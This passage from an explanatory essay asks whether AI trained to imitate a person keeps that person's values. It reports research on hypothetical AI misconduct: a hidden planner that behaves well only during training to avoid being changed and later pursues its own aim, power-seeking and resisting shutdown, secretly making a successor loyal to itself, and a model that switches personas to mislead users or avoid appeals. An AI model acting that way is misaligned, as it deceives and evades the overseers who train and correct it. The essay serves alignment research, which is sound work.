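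The second step is true of perfect prediction, but commenters on the 2023 post pointed out that this is weak evidence of what a real model, with limited size and data, will learn. Such a model can fail to predict the primes and still score well. The easiest way to predict a systematic error may also be to repeat the reasoning that leads to it. So the third step doesn't follow from the second alone. It depends on whether working as Ana does is easier to learn than some other way of predicting her.

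In the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an optimist asks why the comparison with drunkenness doesn't also prove that a network can predict the answers to clock arithmetic without doing clock arithmetic. Researchers have examined small networks trained on such problems and found that they do the arithmetic, by arranging the numbers in a circle much like a clock face. A pessimist answers that arithmetic involves nothing besides getting the answer, whereas being drunk would interfere with the actress's other work.

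Ana's concern for patients seems to fall somewhere between the two. To predict her ruling on the man with the lung disease, the system has to work out what he would want and how far that outweighs his directive, but it doesn't have to feel sorry for him. If it acted on the result, it would do most of what the hospital needs from her concern. The optimist similarly says that nobody minds whether the actress is "really drunk" if she stays in character.

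The pessimist replies that a model of a nice person need not control the AI that contains it, just as an employee's beliefs about what the boss wants don't control the employee. The optimist thinks this misdescribes language models, because a language model is itself the model of people, with no separate agent containing it. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the imitator has aims of its own, because an imitator without them is not dangerous, and Yudkowsky's four steps don't show that it has any.

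### Where separate aims might come from

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, suggested one source of such aims in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People make decisions partly by planning, so a system that reproduces their decisions well should learn something close to their planning, though probably not an exact copy. For example, Ana may plan only as far as the end of a patient's illness, and the system might learn to plan without that limit. A system that plans decades ahead has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, almost whatever its goal is. Krueger was unsure how much this matters. He noted that errors in the copy may be fairly harmless, and that engineers could use only kinds of model that don't plan.

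Cohen and Hutter state this argument more strongly than Krueger did, and answer it along with five others. The argument, in their version, is that "achieve X" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", and that an imitator will find some human actions that fit the simpler idea and adopt that idea in similar situations. It adds that the best way to achieve almost anything begins with taking control of humanity.

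They reply that a predictor has to explain its whole record. An account in which Ana acts like a person on most files and like a perfect optimizer on a few is more complicated than one in which she always acts like a person. Also, no human action has ever been optimal in this sense. Engineers work extremely hard to make smaller computer chips, but they don't take over the world first to improve their chances of success.

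This deals with the perfect optimizer, but less well with Krueger's original worry about limits. Ana's record shows plainly that she doesn't seize the hospital to help her patients. But if she never had the chance to override one patient's wishes to set a precedent that would help a thousand later patients, her record may not show whether she would. A system that planned further ahead than she does could match her on every old file and still differ from her when such a case came up.

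Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to compute next. The part of the system that makes those choices has a goal, accurate prediction, and it could predict better if it controlled all the world's computers. Cohen and Hutter answer that this goal is very short-term, since it ends when the prediction comes out. That part of the system would also need some reason to treat its choices as affecting the outside world. So far its choices have affected only the computation it belongs to, so the simplest account of their effects covers only that computation. Extending the account to the physical computer and the world around it requires extra rules, which nothing that has happened supports. Detailed knowledge of the Earth doesn't supply those rules, because facts about what did happen don't establish what would happen after a different choice.

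Their reply holds for a network trained only to predict recorded text, because the next word in training is always the one the person wrote, whatever the network guessed. The reply doesn't hold for a system that engineers have trained to use a web browser and scored on the results, since that system's choices visibly changed things outside it.

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must itself be able to work out how to reach goals. Cohen and Hutter do not dispute that it would have some of this ability, in the slightly lazy form that people have. But working out a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict Ana's next email to a reluctant surgeon, the system may have to work out how to persuade him. It uses that plan to make a better guess at her email, and the plan serves Ana's purpose in writing it.

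The other two arguments need more unusual circumstances:

- Christiano described a predictor that takes seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will slip in well-timed mistakes to gain influence over our world. He thought this possible, not likely. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to pick our world from all those worth influencing, and a hypothesis that picks from the same worlds without the beings is simpler.
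- Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, imagined an imitator that comes to treat its own words as part of a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter think this would happen only if somebody deliberately began such a story. Even then, the imitator would write what a human author would, and no human author can supply a plan that works.

### A planner that behaves only during training

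Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 how a learned system might behave well only while engineers are training it. Their examples were agents trained by reward, and Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for imitators. Suppose the network trained on Ana's rulings comes to contain a planner that has its own aim and knows how she would rule. The planner has worked out that training changes the network whenever its answer differs from hers. To keep itself intact, it gives her answer every time, so it scores as well in training as an honest imitation would. It waits until the hospital puts the system to work before pursuing its own aim.

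Cohen and Hutter first object that such a planner would need beliefs that don't help it predict. It would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that it will survive the next update to the network, and that someone will eventually deploy it.

Their second objection seems stronger if we grant that the planner exists. Some part of the network must work out what Ana would do, or the answers would be wrong. During training, the planner only has to approve that part's answer, and "a rock could do that". Each adjustment pushes the network towards better predictions, so training should gradually repurpose the planner's connections for something more useful, such as spotting the files where Ana makes an exception. The planner can't steer the adjustments to prevent this, because its only safe choice is to approve.

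Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive and that it depends on how engineers build the network. The planner might share its connections with the part that predicts Ana. Even then, they expect the planner to deteriorate, much as a network trained to recognise both photographs and recordings would get worse at recordings if later training used only photographs.

The planner could take a long time to fade from a network that already predicts well. Ordinary training changes a connection according to how much a small change in it would affect the score, and a planner that only approves may affect the score very little. However, Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that such a system *might* arise, and a planner is much less useful to a system that has learned only to predict than to one trained to achieve results.

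### From accurate on average to accurate where it matters

As described earlier, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitators will imitate people well, and that an imitator that took control of humanity and let it die out would be a very poor imitation of anyone.

The point about control is weaker than the one about extinction. Nobody has ever been able to take control of humanity, so we can learn little from history about who would do it given the chance, and plenty of people have wanted more power than they got. It is much safer to assume that very few people would accept human extinction, since their own families would die too.

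The claim that advanced imitators will be good ones is harder to assess, because training measures their average accuracy over the cases in the record. Suppose one of Ana's 500 files had offered her a chance to gain power over the hospital, and she refused. An imitator that matched her exactly on the other 499 but gave refusal only a 50% chance on that one would have an average penalty of (log 2)/500, or about 0.0014 nats per ruling. This penalty is small, but training could reduce it. If no file had offered such a chance, the penalty would be zero, however long training lasted and whatever the system would do with power.

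So a high training score cannot establish that an imitator would be accurate in a position of power, because that depends on how it generalises. Cohen and Hutter can fairly reply that a hidden aim is always something extra, which a learner that prefers simple explanations will tend to leave out. An idealised Bayesian imitator would still give a little weight to the possibility that Ana starts to seek power after some unprecedented event. It would rarely act on that possibility, but the reward-seeking agents in the theorem by Cohen and colleagues can exploit it.

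Real networks are not Bayesian reasoners, and nobody knows how reliably their training leaves out unnecessary aims.

### When simulating costs no more than predicting

Wyeth takes a middle position in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. He accepts the alien actress argument and suspects that imitation by very large networks is not safe by default, but he thinks the argument also contains a hint about how to avoid the problem.

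Suppose somebody had a program that behaved just like Ana, including the randomness in her behavior. Each run would produce only one ruling, so to find out how likely she was to write a particular sentence, they would have to run the program many times and count how often the sentence appeared. Predicting her tenth word from the first nine would be harder still. With the simplest method, they would discard every run in which the first nine words came out differently. If each word had a one-in-five chance of matching, only about one run in two million would be left. Better methods exist, but they also tend to work less well as the text gets longer. Supplying such probabilities, as the network has to do, is therefore harder than simulating Ana, and something that isn't a simulation of her may do it better.

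If a person's behavior were fully deterministic, a single simulation of her would predict it with certainty, and predicting her would take no more computation than simulating her. Wyeth therefore suggests making prediction as easy as possible by giving the imitator recordings of the person's brain activity along with each situation. With very recent recordings, the network could just detect a decision the person had already made, so engineers would supply older and older recordings as training went on.

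He adds that engineers should train the imitator from scratch, so that it probably won't begin much smarter than the person if the precautions fail. They must also give it everything outside the person that affects the decision. If they left out what a patient's daughter said, the network would have to predict the daughter as well, which would make the task hard again. He calls this second requirement the biggest obstacle to the proposal.

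The proposal usefully changes the problem, but it is an untested conjecture. If the simulation were as easy to learn as the actress, the actress would lose her advantage but the simulation would not gain one, and a network might still find a shortcut that is easier to learn than either. People are also not fully deterministic at the level of detail that ordinary records capture. Park's participants changed some of their survey answers within two weeks, though brain recordings might explain part of that variation. Wyeth regards what remains as an ordinary machine learning problem about generalisation. Wei Dai replied that failure under distribution shift has been a notorious problem in that field for years and that he had not heard of much progress.

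### Characters in models that only predict

Language models are the learned imitators that researchers can test today. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, distinguish the model from the characters it plays. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, can continue a speech by a politician or an argument between two colleagues, and to do this it must represent what those people want. Developers can turn it into a simple chatbot by giving it a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and letting it write the Assistant's lines. Anthropic, where all three work, calls this stage "pure roleplay". Later training, called post-training, refines the Assistant character.

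This account leaves two things to find out about a chatbot: what its character values, and whether the model playing the character has any aims besides. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on the model:

- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in horror stories, the model has alien aims of its own and plays the Assistant only as a means to them. This is close to Yudkowsky's actress.
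- On the "operating system" view, the model has no aims at all. It runs the character much as the laws of physics run a person.
- On the "router" view, the model has a simple learned mechanism that chooses which character to play, and the choice can serve an aim that none of the characters has.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a model without aims will still produce power-seeking behaviour if it has learned to predict people or AIs who seek power. Prediction can also require looking ahead. For example, predicting a chess player's next move requires considering the moves after it.

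Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested where such behaviour comes from. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, which had seen different amounts of text about AI, and gave them scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. For some scenarios the researchers had written training documents about similar situations, and for others they had not. Before any post-training, the models chose the bad action this often:

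| Training text | Scenarios with related documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Picking at random would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had little consistent preference. The large drop in the last row shows that the character's behavior follows what the training text describes. This matters for Ana's hospital, because a system told that it is an AI standing in for her may draw on what people have written about AIs as well as on her rulings. But the result concerns only the character, not any aims the model itself might have, since a skilled actress would also play whichever kind of AI the script called for.

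Marks and colleagues tested more directly whether the model itself has preferences. They wrote messages in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give the AI, and had the model continue the user's words from the point where the result appears. A model with preferences of its own might assign a higher probability to the result that led to its preferred task. Across 50 versions, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side a probability of about 50%, as expected of a model that only predicts text.

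*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that base models can't recognise when they are generating the text themselves, but post-trained models can. A planner that behaved well only during training would need a similar ability.

Neither result rules out a model that has aims of its own behind the character it plays. The pessimist in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* observes that a con man will repay a five-dollar loan to get a bigger one, so good behaviour could be a way to gain trust. But a base model that can't recognise its own words is unlikely to be deceiving people this way. So far, the evidence on models that only predict fits the operating system view, in which the model runs characters without having aims of its own, better than the shoggoth view, in which it has them.

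### What training by reward adds

After post-training, the model's predicted coin flips were no longer evenly split. In one version, heads meant a simple question about dice and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favored the outcome the Assistant would prefer, even though it was writing the user's words.

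Marks and colleagues see several possible explanations. The model itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits may have spread to every character the model plays, or the model may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. Other observations are evidence against a strong shoggoth view. Outside conversations, post-trained models mostly still continue text as base models do. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a bare request for a poem about cats as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. In one study they cite, fewer than 1% of the internal features researchers could identify were new after post-training.

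They give an example of how a router could deceive people even if none of the characters it plays is dishonest. A base model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would honestly say he knows nothing about the 2024 Olympics, but the user would still be misled about what the model knows.

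Something similar could happen to Ana's system if the hospital rewarded it for avoiding appeals. It might learn to play a firm adviser for families who rarely complain and a yielding one for families with lawyers. Each adviser could be sincere and recognisably like Ana, but the choice between them would serve the aim of avoiding appeals, which Ana never had.

Marks and colleagues expect that reward will usually refine an existing character, because reusing one is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. But learning from scratch is clearly possible, since programs trained by reward alone have become superhuman at chess and Go without any human character to draw on. Marks and colleagues think much heavier post-training could make this more likely, though they had not noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew greatly. They say they are unsure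 how complete the account is.

What a model learns by prediction can survive post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same post-training, which included learning from preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, against 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Oddly, the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AIs behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, so a character's origins don't affect its behavior in a simple way.

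The Assistant also isn't modeled on any single person. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay constant across everything one speaker writes, and describes the idea that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers. If so, its values could be a mix that nobody intended.

Cohen and Hutter limit their reassurance to systems trained to imitate. They regard agents trained by reward to plan over the long term as a real danger, and they want regulators to treat the two differently. If Ana's hospital starts from a commercial chatbot, as most hospitals probably would, their argument doesn't cover the resulting model. Although the hospital trains it only on Ana's rulings, the chatbot has already been trained by reward.

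## Copying how a person reasons and learns

An imitator might have hidden aims that its behaviour doesn't show, or it might do far less thinking than its behaviour suggests. Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that converses as well as a person but does no thinking.

### A table of every answer

Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To make the remarks convincing, they pick a personality, such as that of Block's Aunt Bertha, and write what she would say. Each time somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine could pass for Aunt Bertha for an hour, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers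 did all the thinking.

Nobody could build Block's machine, which picks its replies from a list of sensible conversations. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences and an hour-long conversation uses 100 of them, the list has up to 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block needs the machine only to be logically possible, because he is arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly.

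A lookup table for Ana would hold a ruling for every possible file, including the right one for the man with the lung disease. It would always rule as she would, but a table has no wishes for any patient, so even identical behaviour does not guarantee shared values. Patients would still get the same rulings as they would from Ana, though, so copying her reasoning seems unnecessary.

Filling in the table is the hard part. Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), which is about consciousness, argues that a table with human-like answers would not arise by luck. Whatever filled it in, or picked it out from all the possible tables, must have had a mind or a model of one. Yudkowsky compares the table to a mobile phone, which transmits talk about consciousness only because somebody is speaking at the other end. To work out what Ana would say about drugs that nobody has invented, the programmers filling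 in her table would need Ana herself or a good model of how she thinks.

The case for the cognitive grain is therefore practical. Nobody can list new situations in advance, so an imitation has to work out its answers as those situations arise. It is most likely to keep agreeing with Ana if it uses her concepts, reasons from them as she does, and learns what she would learn from experience.

Block also describes a computer that uses a theory of someone's psychology to calculate what that person would do next. It could handle new situations without a separate entry for each. Block doubts that such a machine would really think, but a patient mainly needs its predictions to be correct.

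Block's argument does not establish how much of Ana's reasoning an imitation has to match. He says it would be chauvinistic to call Martians unintelligent just because they process information differently from us, and a Martian might make an excellent ethics adviser. Researchers have made different guesses about what to copy.

### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, proposes AI that reasons in the same steps a person would. Conjecture wanted a chess program, for example, to play well because it thinks about the game as a good human player does. It wasn't trying to simulate neurons. Any software could carry out a step, as long as it did what a human mind would do there and had no hidden side effects. Conjecture called computation that works for reasons nobody understands "Magic", and wanted engineers to use as little of it as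 possible and keep track of where they used it.

The goal of cognitive emulation was a system whose abilities people could predict and keep within the human range, where existing laws and institutions work reasonably well. Conjecture suggested testing this by replacing the humans in any scheme that includes them with these systems and checking that the scheme's behaviour hardly changes. People would trust a cognitive emulation because they could understand how it worked, whereas they would trust a brain emulation, whose workings would remain obscure, because they trusted the copying process.

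Ana's hospital could use a replacement that passed this test, but would still have to tell it what to care about. Conjecture expected emotions, values and desires to be largely separable from human-like reasoning, and planned to leave most of them out so that a careful user could direct the system at many tasks.

It's also doubtful that reasoning can be cleanly separated from values. Ana uses reasoning to distinguish the slow death on a machine that the man feared from three weeks on a ventilator followed by a cure, but she looks for that distinction because she cares what he wanted.

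Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because other developers were racing to build powerful AI, so outsiders had little to test. *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* complained that people would have to take the system's safety on trust, and asked whether the project was "just another horse entering the race".

Conjecture's other material makes more modest claims about minds. *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* describes automating real workflows with systems built from components, where engineers use language models sparingly and only for specific, predictable tasks. Conjecture had published a roadmap for "Cognitive Software" by December 2024, according to a copy of its research list on the Longterm Wiki. Building software this way may well make it more predictable, but it doesn't give the hospital a method for copying how Ana in particular reasons.

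### Training on thoughts as well as actions

Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune took a more direct approach in *Thought Cloning* (2023), training a model on both the demonstrator's actions and the demonstrator's thoughts at each step, expressed in words. One part of the model takes in the instructions, the scene and the model's earlier thoughts, then writes the next thought. Another part reads that thought and chooses an action. Training corrects mistakes in both the thoughts and the actions.

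The researchers tested thought cloning in a simple grid world of rooms, doors, keys and balls, where an agent has to follow written instructions. The thought clone learned faster than a behaviour clone and performed better in the end. A model with the same two parts but no training on thoughts did worse, so the added parts alone do not explain the gain. The thought clone's advantage grew on tasks harder than those in the training data. When the researchers supplied correct thoughts, the agent succeeded almost everywhere, which suggests that most of its failures came from poor planning rather than poor execution.

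Readable thoughts also helped with safety. Hu and Clune used a program to halt the agent whenever it stated an intention to do something forbidden, such as touching a red object, and this prevented nearly all violations.

The demonstrator in the experiment, though, was a planning program rather than a person. The researchers translated its internal state into English, so each recorded thought led to the action that followed. Ana's written reasons may be less closely connected to her decisions. If she upheld a directive for the patient's sake but wrote "the document is valid" because the hospital's lawyers liked to see it, a thought clone would learn the reason she wrote for the lawyers. Recording her as she thought aloud over a file would be better, but people often don't know exactly why they decided as they did.

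### Human-like concepts

A learner can draw the wrong lesson from even a person's honest thoughts if it groups situations differently than that person does. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether a system learns people's values more safely if it judges similarity the way people do. For example, a robot scolded for stealing candy should conclude that other thefts are wrong too, without having to try each one.

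A small calculation shows why similarity matters. Suppose a learner knows the moral scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions. Their similarity to each other is p, each has similarity g to a new action, and any action has similarity 1 to itself. The learner that Wynn and colleagues analysed predicts the new action's score as

g(y₁ + y₂)/(1 + p).

Suppose stealing candy and stealing a pen each score −2, with p = 0.5. If the learner gives stealing a wallet a similarity of 0.6 to both, it predicts −1.6 and should avoid it. If the similarity is only 0.1, it predicts about −0.27, so stealing a wallet seems almost harmless. In both cases, the learner has the right scores for stealing candy and stealing a pen.

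To test this with human judgments, the researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". People rated them from 0 to 100 for morality and, in a later experiment, on ten values including honesty and fairness. For the ten values, the researchers averaged the ratings of 20 people. People also judged how similar each pair of actions was. The researchers then obtained similarity scores from 16 programs that turn text into numbers and from several GPT models.

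The researchers gave each model's similarity scores to the same simple learning program, which could not change them. The program had 1,000 turns to choose among 25 of the actions, and each choice earned a reward close to that action's human rating. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. They ran this test 100 times for each model.

Models whose similarity judgments were closer to people's led to better choices, both during learning and on the unseen actions. They also led to fewer actions that people had rated below 50, so the learner did less harm while learning what people valued. Similarity between old and new actions mattered more than similarity among the old ones, as expected from the mathematics. When the researchers instead rewarded the program for choosing long descriptions, human-like similarity was no longer the best guide, so it helps with learning human values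 in particular and not with every task.

The models in this comparison differed in many other ways, so some of the benefit might come from better general language ability. Wynn and colleagues also ran more than 2,300 simulations in which they deliberately corrupted the similarity scores. The program's choices got worse as the corruption increased, and past a certain point it would have done better without the similarity scores. These simulations give cleaner evidence of cause and effect, but the uncorrupted similarity scores were unusually helpful because they came directly from the moral scores the program had to learn.

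The one exception among the ten scales was people's ratings of how *difficult* each action was, where human-like similarity gave no significant advantage on unseen actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that this is because difficulty depends so much on who is doing the task. For Ana's hospital, this exception may matter more than the other nine results. The study used average ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and found that concepts shared by people in general help a system learn what those people value on average. Ana's imitation also has to capture what distinguishes her from other advisers, and Wynn and colleagues leave matching a particular individual's concepts to future work.

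### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

Another possibility is that a model will pick up human reasoning if it is trained on enough human choices. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues tried this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on 160 psychology experiments written out in words. The data included more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, in tasks such as gambling, memory and learning by trial and error.

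The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people it had not seen better than the original Llama did. It also beat psychologists' specialised mathematical models on almost every experiment. It still predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a task, changed its structure, or gave the model logic problems of a kind missing from its training data. Its internal activity also predicted human brain scans better than Llama's did, although the researchers had not trained it on any scans.

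Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but doubt that it models cognition. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, and a model of human memory should have a similar limit. Marr recommended this kind of evidence because differences in method show up at the limits of performance.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions Centaur was given for some tasks. In one condition, they told it always to give the same answer. On some of these tasks, Centaur still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions. It seems to have used patterns in the answers that had little to do with understanding the task, much as an imitation of Ana could rely on the nurse's booking. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur was better at predicting a person's next choice than at taking part in an experiment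 itself, where its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

Centaur's success on altered tasks is evidence that human choices contain reusable information about how people decide. But most of that information is about what people have in common, and Peng and colleagues found that a model trained this way produced no better digital twins than ordinary language models did.

### Whether a frozen model can keep learning

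Ana would have kept learning after she left the hospital. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it by default. A language model ordinarily retains nothing from one conversation to the next.

Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that training by imitation cannot supply this ability in practice. He imagines a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, changing its own weights as it plays. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is trained on a million steps of this process to predict the program's moves. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. It may play as well as the program it imitates, but Byrnes does not expect it to keep improving over another ten million moves and discover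 strategies the program never used in the training examples. To do that, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights using only its own temporary activity.

An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could copy how a person learns, since it would consider every possible program, including the one that carries out the person's learning. A real transformer is limited to the computations its architecture can perform. Byrnes therefore thinks a language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics. He doubts that it can imitate Joe's studying well enough for the imitated Joe to learn a field that the training data never covered.

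Byrnes separates knowledge from information. A database can give a model new facts, but a caveman with a shelf of engineering textbooks still couldn't design a laser scanner. Byrnes suggests a test in which engineers remove all linear algebra from a model's training text, then put textbooks on the subject in its context window, the text it can consult as it answers. A student would spend weeks on the books, and understanding matrices would later help her understand eigenvectors. The model's weights are frozen, so it has to make sense of the books afresh for each word it writes. Byrnes predicts that it would fail on hard questions the books do not answer directly.

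One commenter replied that the model could write notes for itself. Each word it writes goes back in at the first layer, so the next step can start from a conclusion that took every layer to reach. Training by reward could teach it to write explanations suited to its own way of reading. Byrnes answered that such notes only add more text to the textbook, and that no textbook can explain eigenvectors in one pass to a reader who has never seen a matrix. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this but thought further scaling might be enough.

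Another commenter blamed the transformer rather than imitation. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many learning steps can build on one another in a single pass, however the model is trained. A network that kept updating an internal state would not have this limit. One reader trained a small network of that kind to imitate a method for choosing among slot machines. The network saw only 50 rounds at a time in training but reportedly kept learning up to round 100. The task is very simple, but the result shows that imitating a learner is possible. Byrnes accepts that a large enough network of this type could do much more in principle, but he expects it to be impossible to train and far too expensive to run.

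Byrnes proposed a chess test to Wyeth, whose alignment plan depends on imitating people. The test would show a model how a program improved from beginner to grandmaster, then ask the model, with its weights frozen, to continue to a far superhuman level. Wyeth was sure that current methods would fail, but he expected future imitators to manage something similar. He had in mind a system that changes its weights while it runs, and that engineers have trained to make those changes as a person would. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if the engineers could write down a family of learning methods that included the human one, which nobody has done.

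Engineers might be tempted to attach some other learning method instead, which would put the person's values at risk. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man player trained on people who are kind to the ghosts. If it keeps learning from the game's score, it will soon stop being kind. A copy of Ana that kept learning from the number of appeals against its rulings could change in the same way, and the argument that pure imitators are safe would no longer apply to it.

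### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

Some of Byrnes's evidence has quickly become outdated. He pointed out that developers spend heavily on training data, that models tend to fall back on familiar ideas when the work requires great originality, and that mathematicians seemed to agree that models had not produced useful new conceptual frames.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture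 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

These results make it hard to argue that language models can only rearrange what people have already worked out. But they don't refute the claim about imitation, because developers train these models with rewards as well as by prediction. Mathematics suits reward training unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof. The results also don't settle the linear algebra question. The models had already learned an enormous amount of mathematics, and even a proof of a famous conjecture might be built from concepts in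 their training data.

The dispute matters less than it may seem for the man with the lung disease, because his file describes the new drug in words the system already understands. The system needs to use a new fact but doesn't need a new concept. The limit would matter more over ten years. Suppose Ana followed many patients home and came to think that advisers had misunderstood what it means to recover. A frozen copy would keep ruling as she did in the year she left, though it would avoid the kind of drift that might leave a continually learning copy numb to its patients.

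### Copying the drives behind the values

If an AI keeps learning for itself, its values will depend on what guides the learning. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) starts from the idea that human brains learn partly by reward, and that innate drives determine what is rewarding. Hunger, for example, makes eating feel good. He asks which social drives engineers should build into a future AI that learns as a brain does.

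Byrnes would start with two drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" works the same way when the friend is thinking about *you*, and Byrnes traces pride, norm-following and much of human honesty to it. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick a fight.

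Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a powerful AI. A system that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward counters this by leading people to take pride in respecting what others want. Ana seems to need both. Her sympathy makes her care that the man could recover, and her respect for patients' wishes stops her from treating everyone who would feel better for it.

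Byrnes is far from confident that this would work. The AI might sympathize with the wrong things, such as teddy bears, or fail to sympathize with humans. Its desire for good results might also gradually overwhelm its pride in behaving well.

Byrnes has gone back and forth on a third problem, which is whether decency depends on the chance of getting caught. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines somebody finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligent AI could think of lies that nobody would discover. But people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and a cartoon character can't be brainwashed. Byrnes also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power. One leader is weak evidence about how a machine with far more power, or several thousand copies of Ana, would behave.

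Conjecture hoped to keep human-like reasoning and remove most human emotions and values. Byrnes thinks engineers should reproduce some of the drives behind those values, but he warns against copying them exactly, because an AI would not grow up in a human body, in a human culture or at human speed.

Byrnes is also not trying to reproduce any particular person. Ana and a colleague who follows every document to the letter probably have nearly the same innate drives. He thinks people come to take pride in a trait because someone they admire values it, or because they already love the thing itself, and both depend on their experiences. An AI with Ana's drives might become a kind and honest adviser, but to make it decide as she would, the hospital would still need her rulings and probably much of her history.

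## Copying the brain

An emulation of Ana's brain would include her history to the extent that her experiences left physical traces there. Engineers would not need to work out her concepts, her drives or her way of learning, because they would copy the tissue that produces them. They would still have to choose how much detail to copy, and her values might depend on a detail they left out.

### Levels of detail

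Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, sort possible brain models into eleven levels, adapted from a scale that John Fiala presented at their workshop in Oxford. From level 4 down, each level mostly adds detail to the one above it:

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Modules that process information, or brain regions and their connections |
| 3 | The average activity of groups of neurons |
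| 4 | Individual neurons that fire, and the changing state of their connections |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents, voltages and chemical modulation |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7–9 | Proteins, gene activity and the layout inside each cell |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, then quantum interactions |

Models at the top of the table need little computing power, but building them requires understanding what each part of the brain does. Models at the bottom use well-understood physics but may be impossible to compute. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants guessed that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two hoped for something coarser, and two thought that some elements from levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. Fiala considered level 4 the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, while others put that minimum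 at level 5.

Sandberg and Bostrom also define levels of success. The first, which fall well short of emulation, are a parts list, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. Next comes a model with the basic activity of some brain, such as sleeping and waking, and then one that behaves and learns as humans in general do. An "individual brain emulation" resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. The most ambitious criteria concern social role, consciousness and personal identity, which the roadmap leaves unexamined.

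This list does not include values by name. "Correct internal and behaviour responses" would presumably cover them, but values are much harder to check than memories and skills.

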